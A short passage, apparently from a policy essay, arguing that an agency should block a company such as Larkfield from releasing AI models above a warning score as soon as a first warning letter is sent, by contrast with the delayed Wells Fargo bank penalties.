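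The ban should also start sooner than the bank penalties did. A central bank can lend to a failing bank to buy time, but Mehta points out that there is no comparable rescue once a harmful AI system has spread. If an agency waited for a revision to fail before imposing any limits, as the bank regulators did with Wells Fargo, Larkfield might already have released the model. It would be safer to block any release above the warning score from the day of the first letter, and reserve tougher sanctions, such as a cap on computing power, for a company that hasn't repaired its framework within the 90 days.
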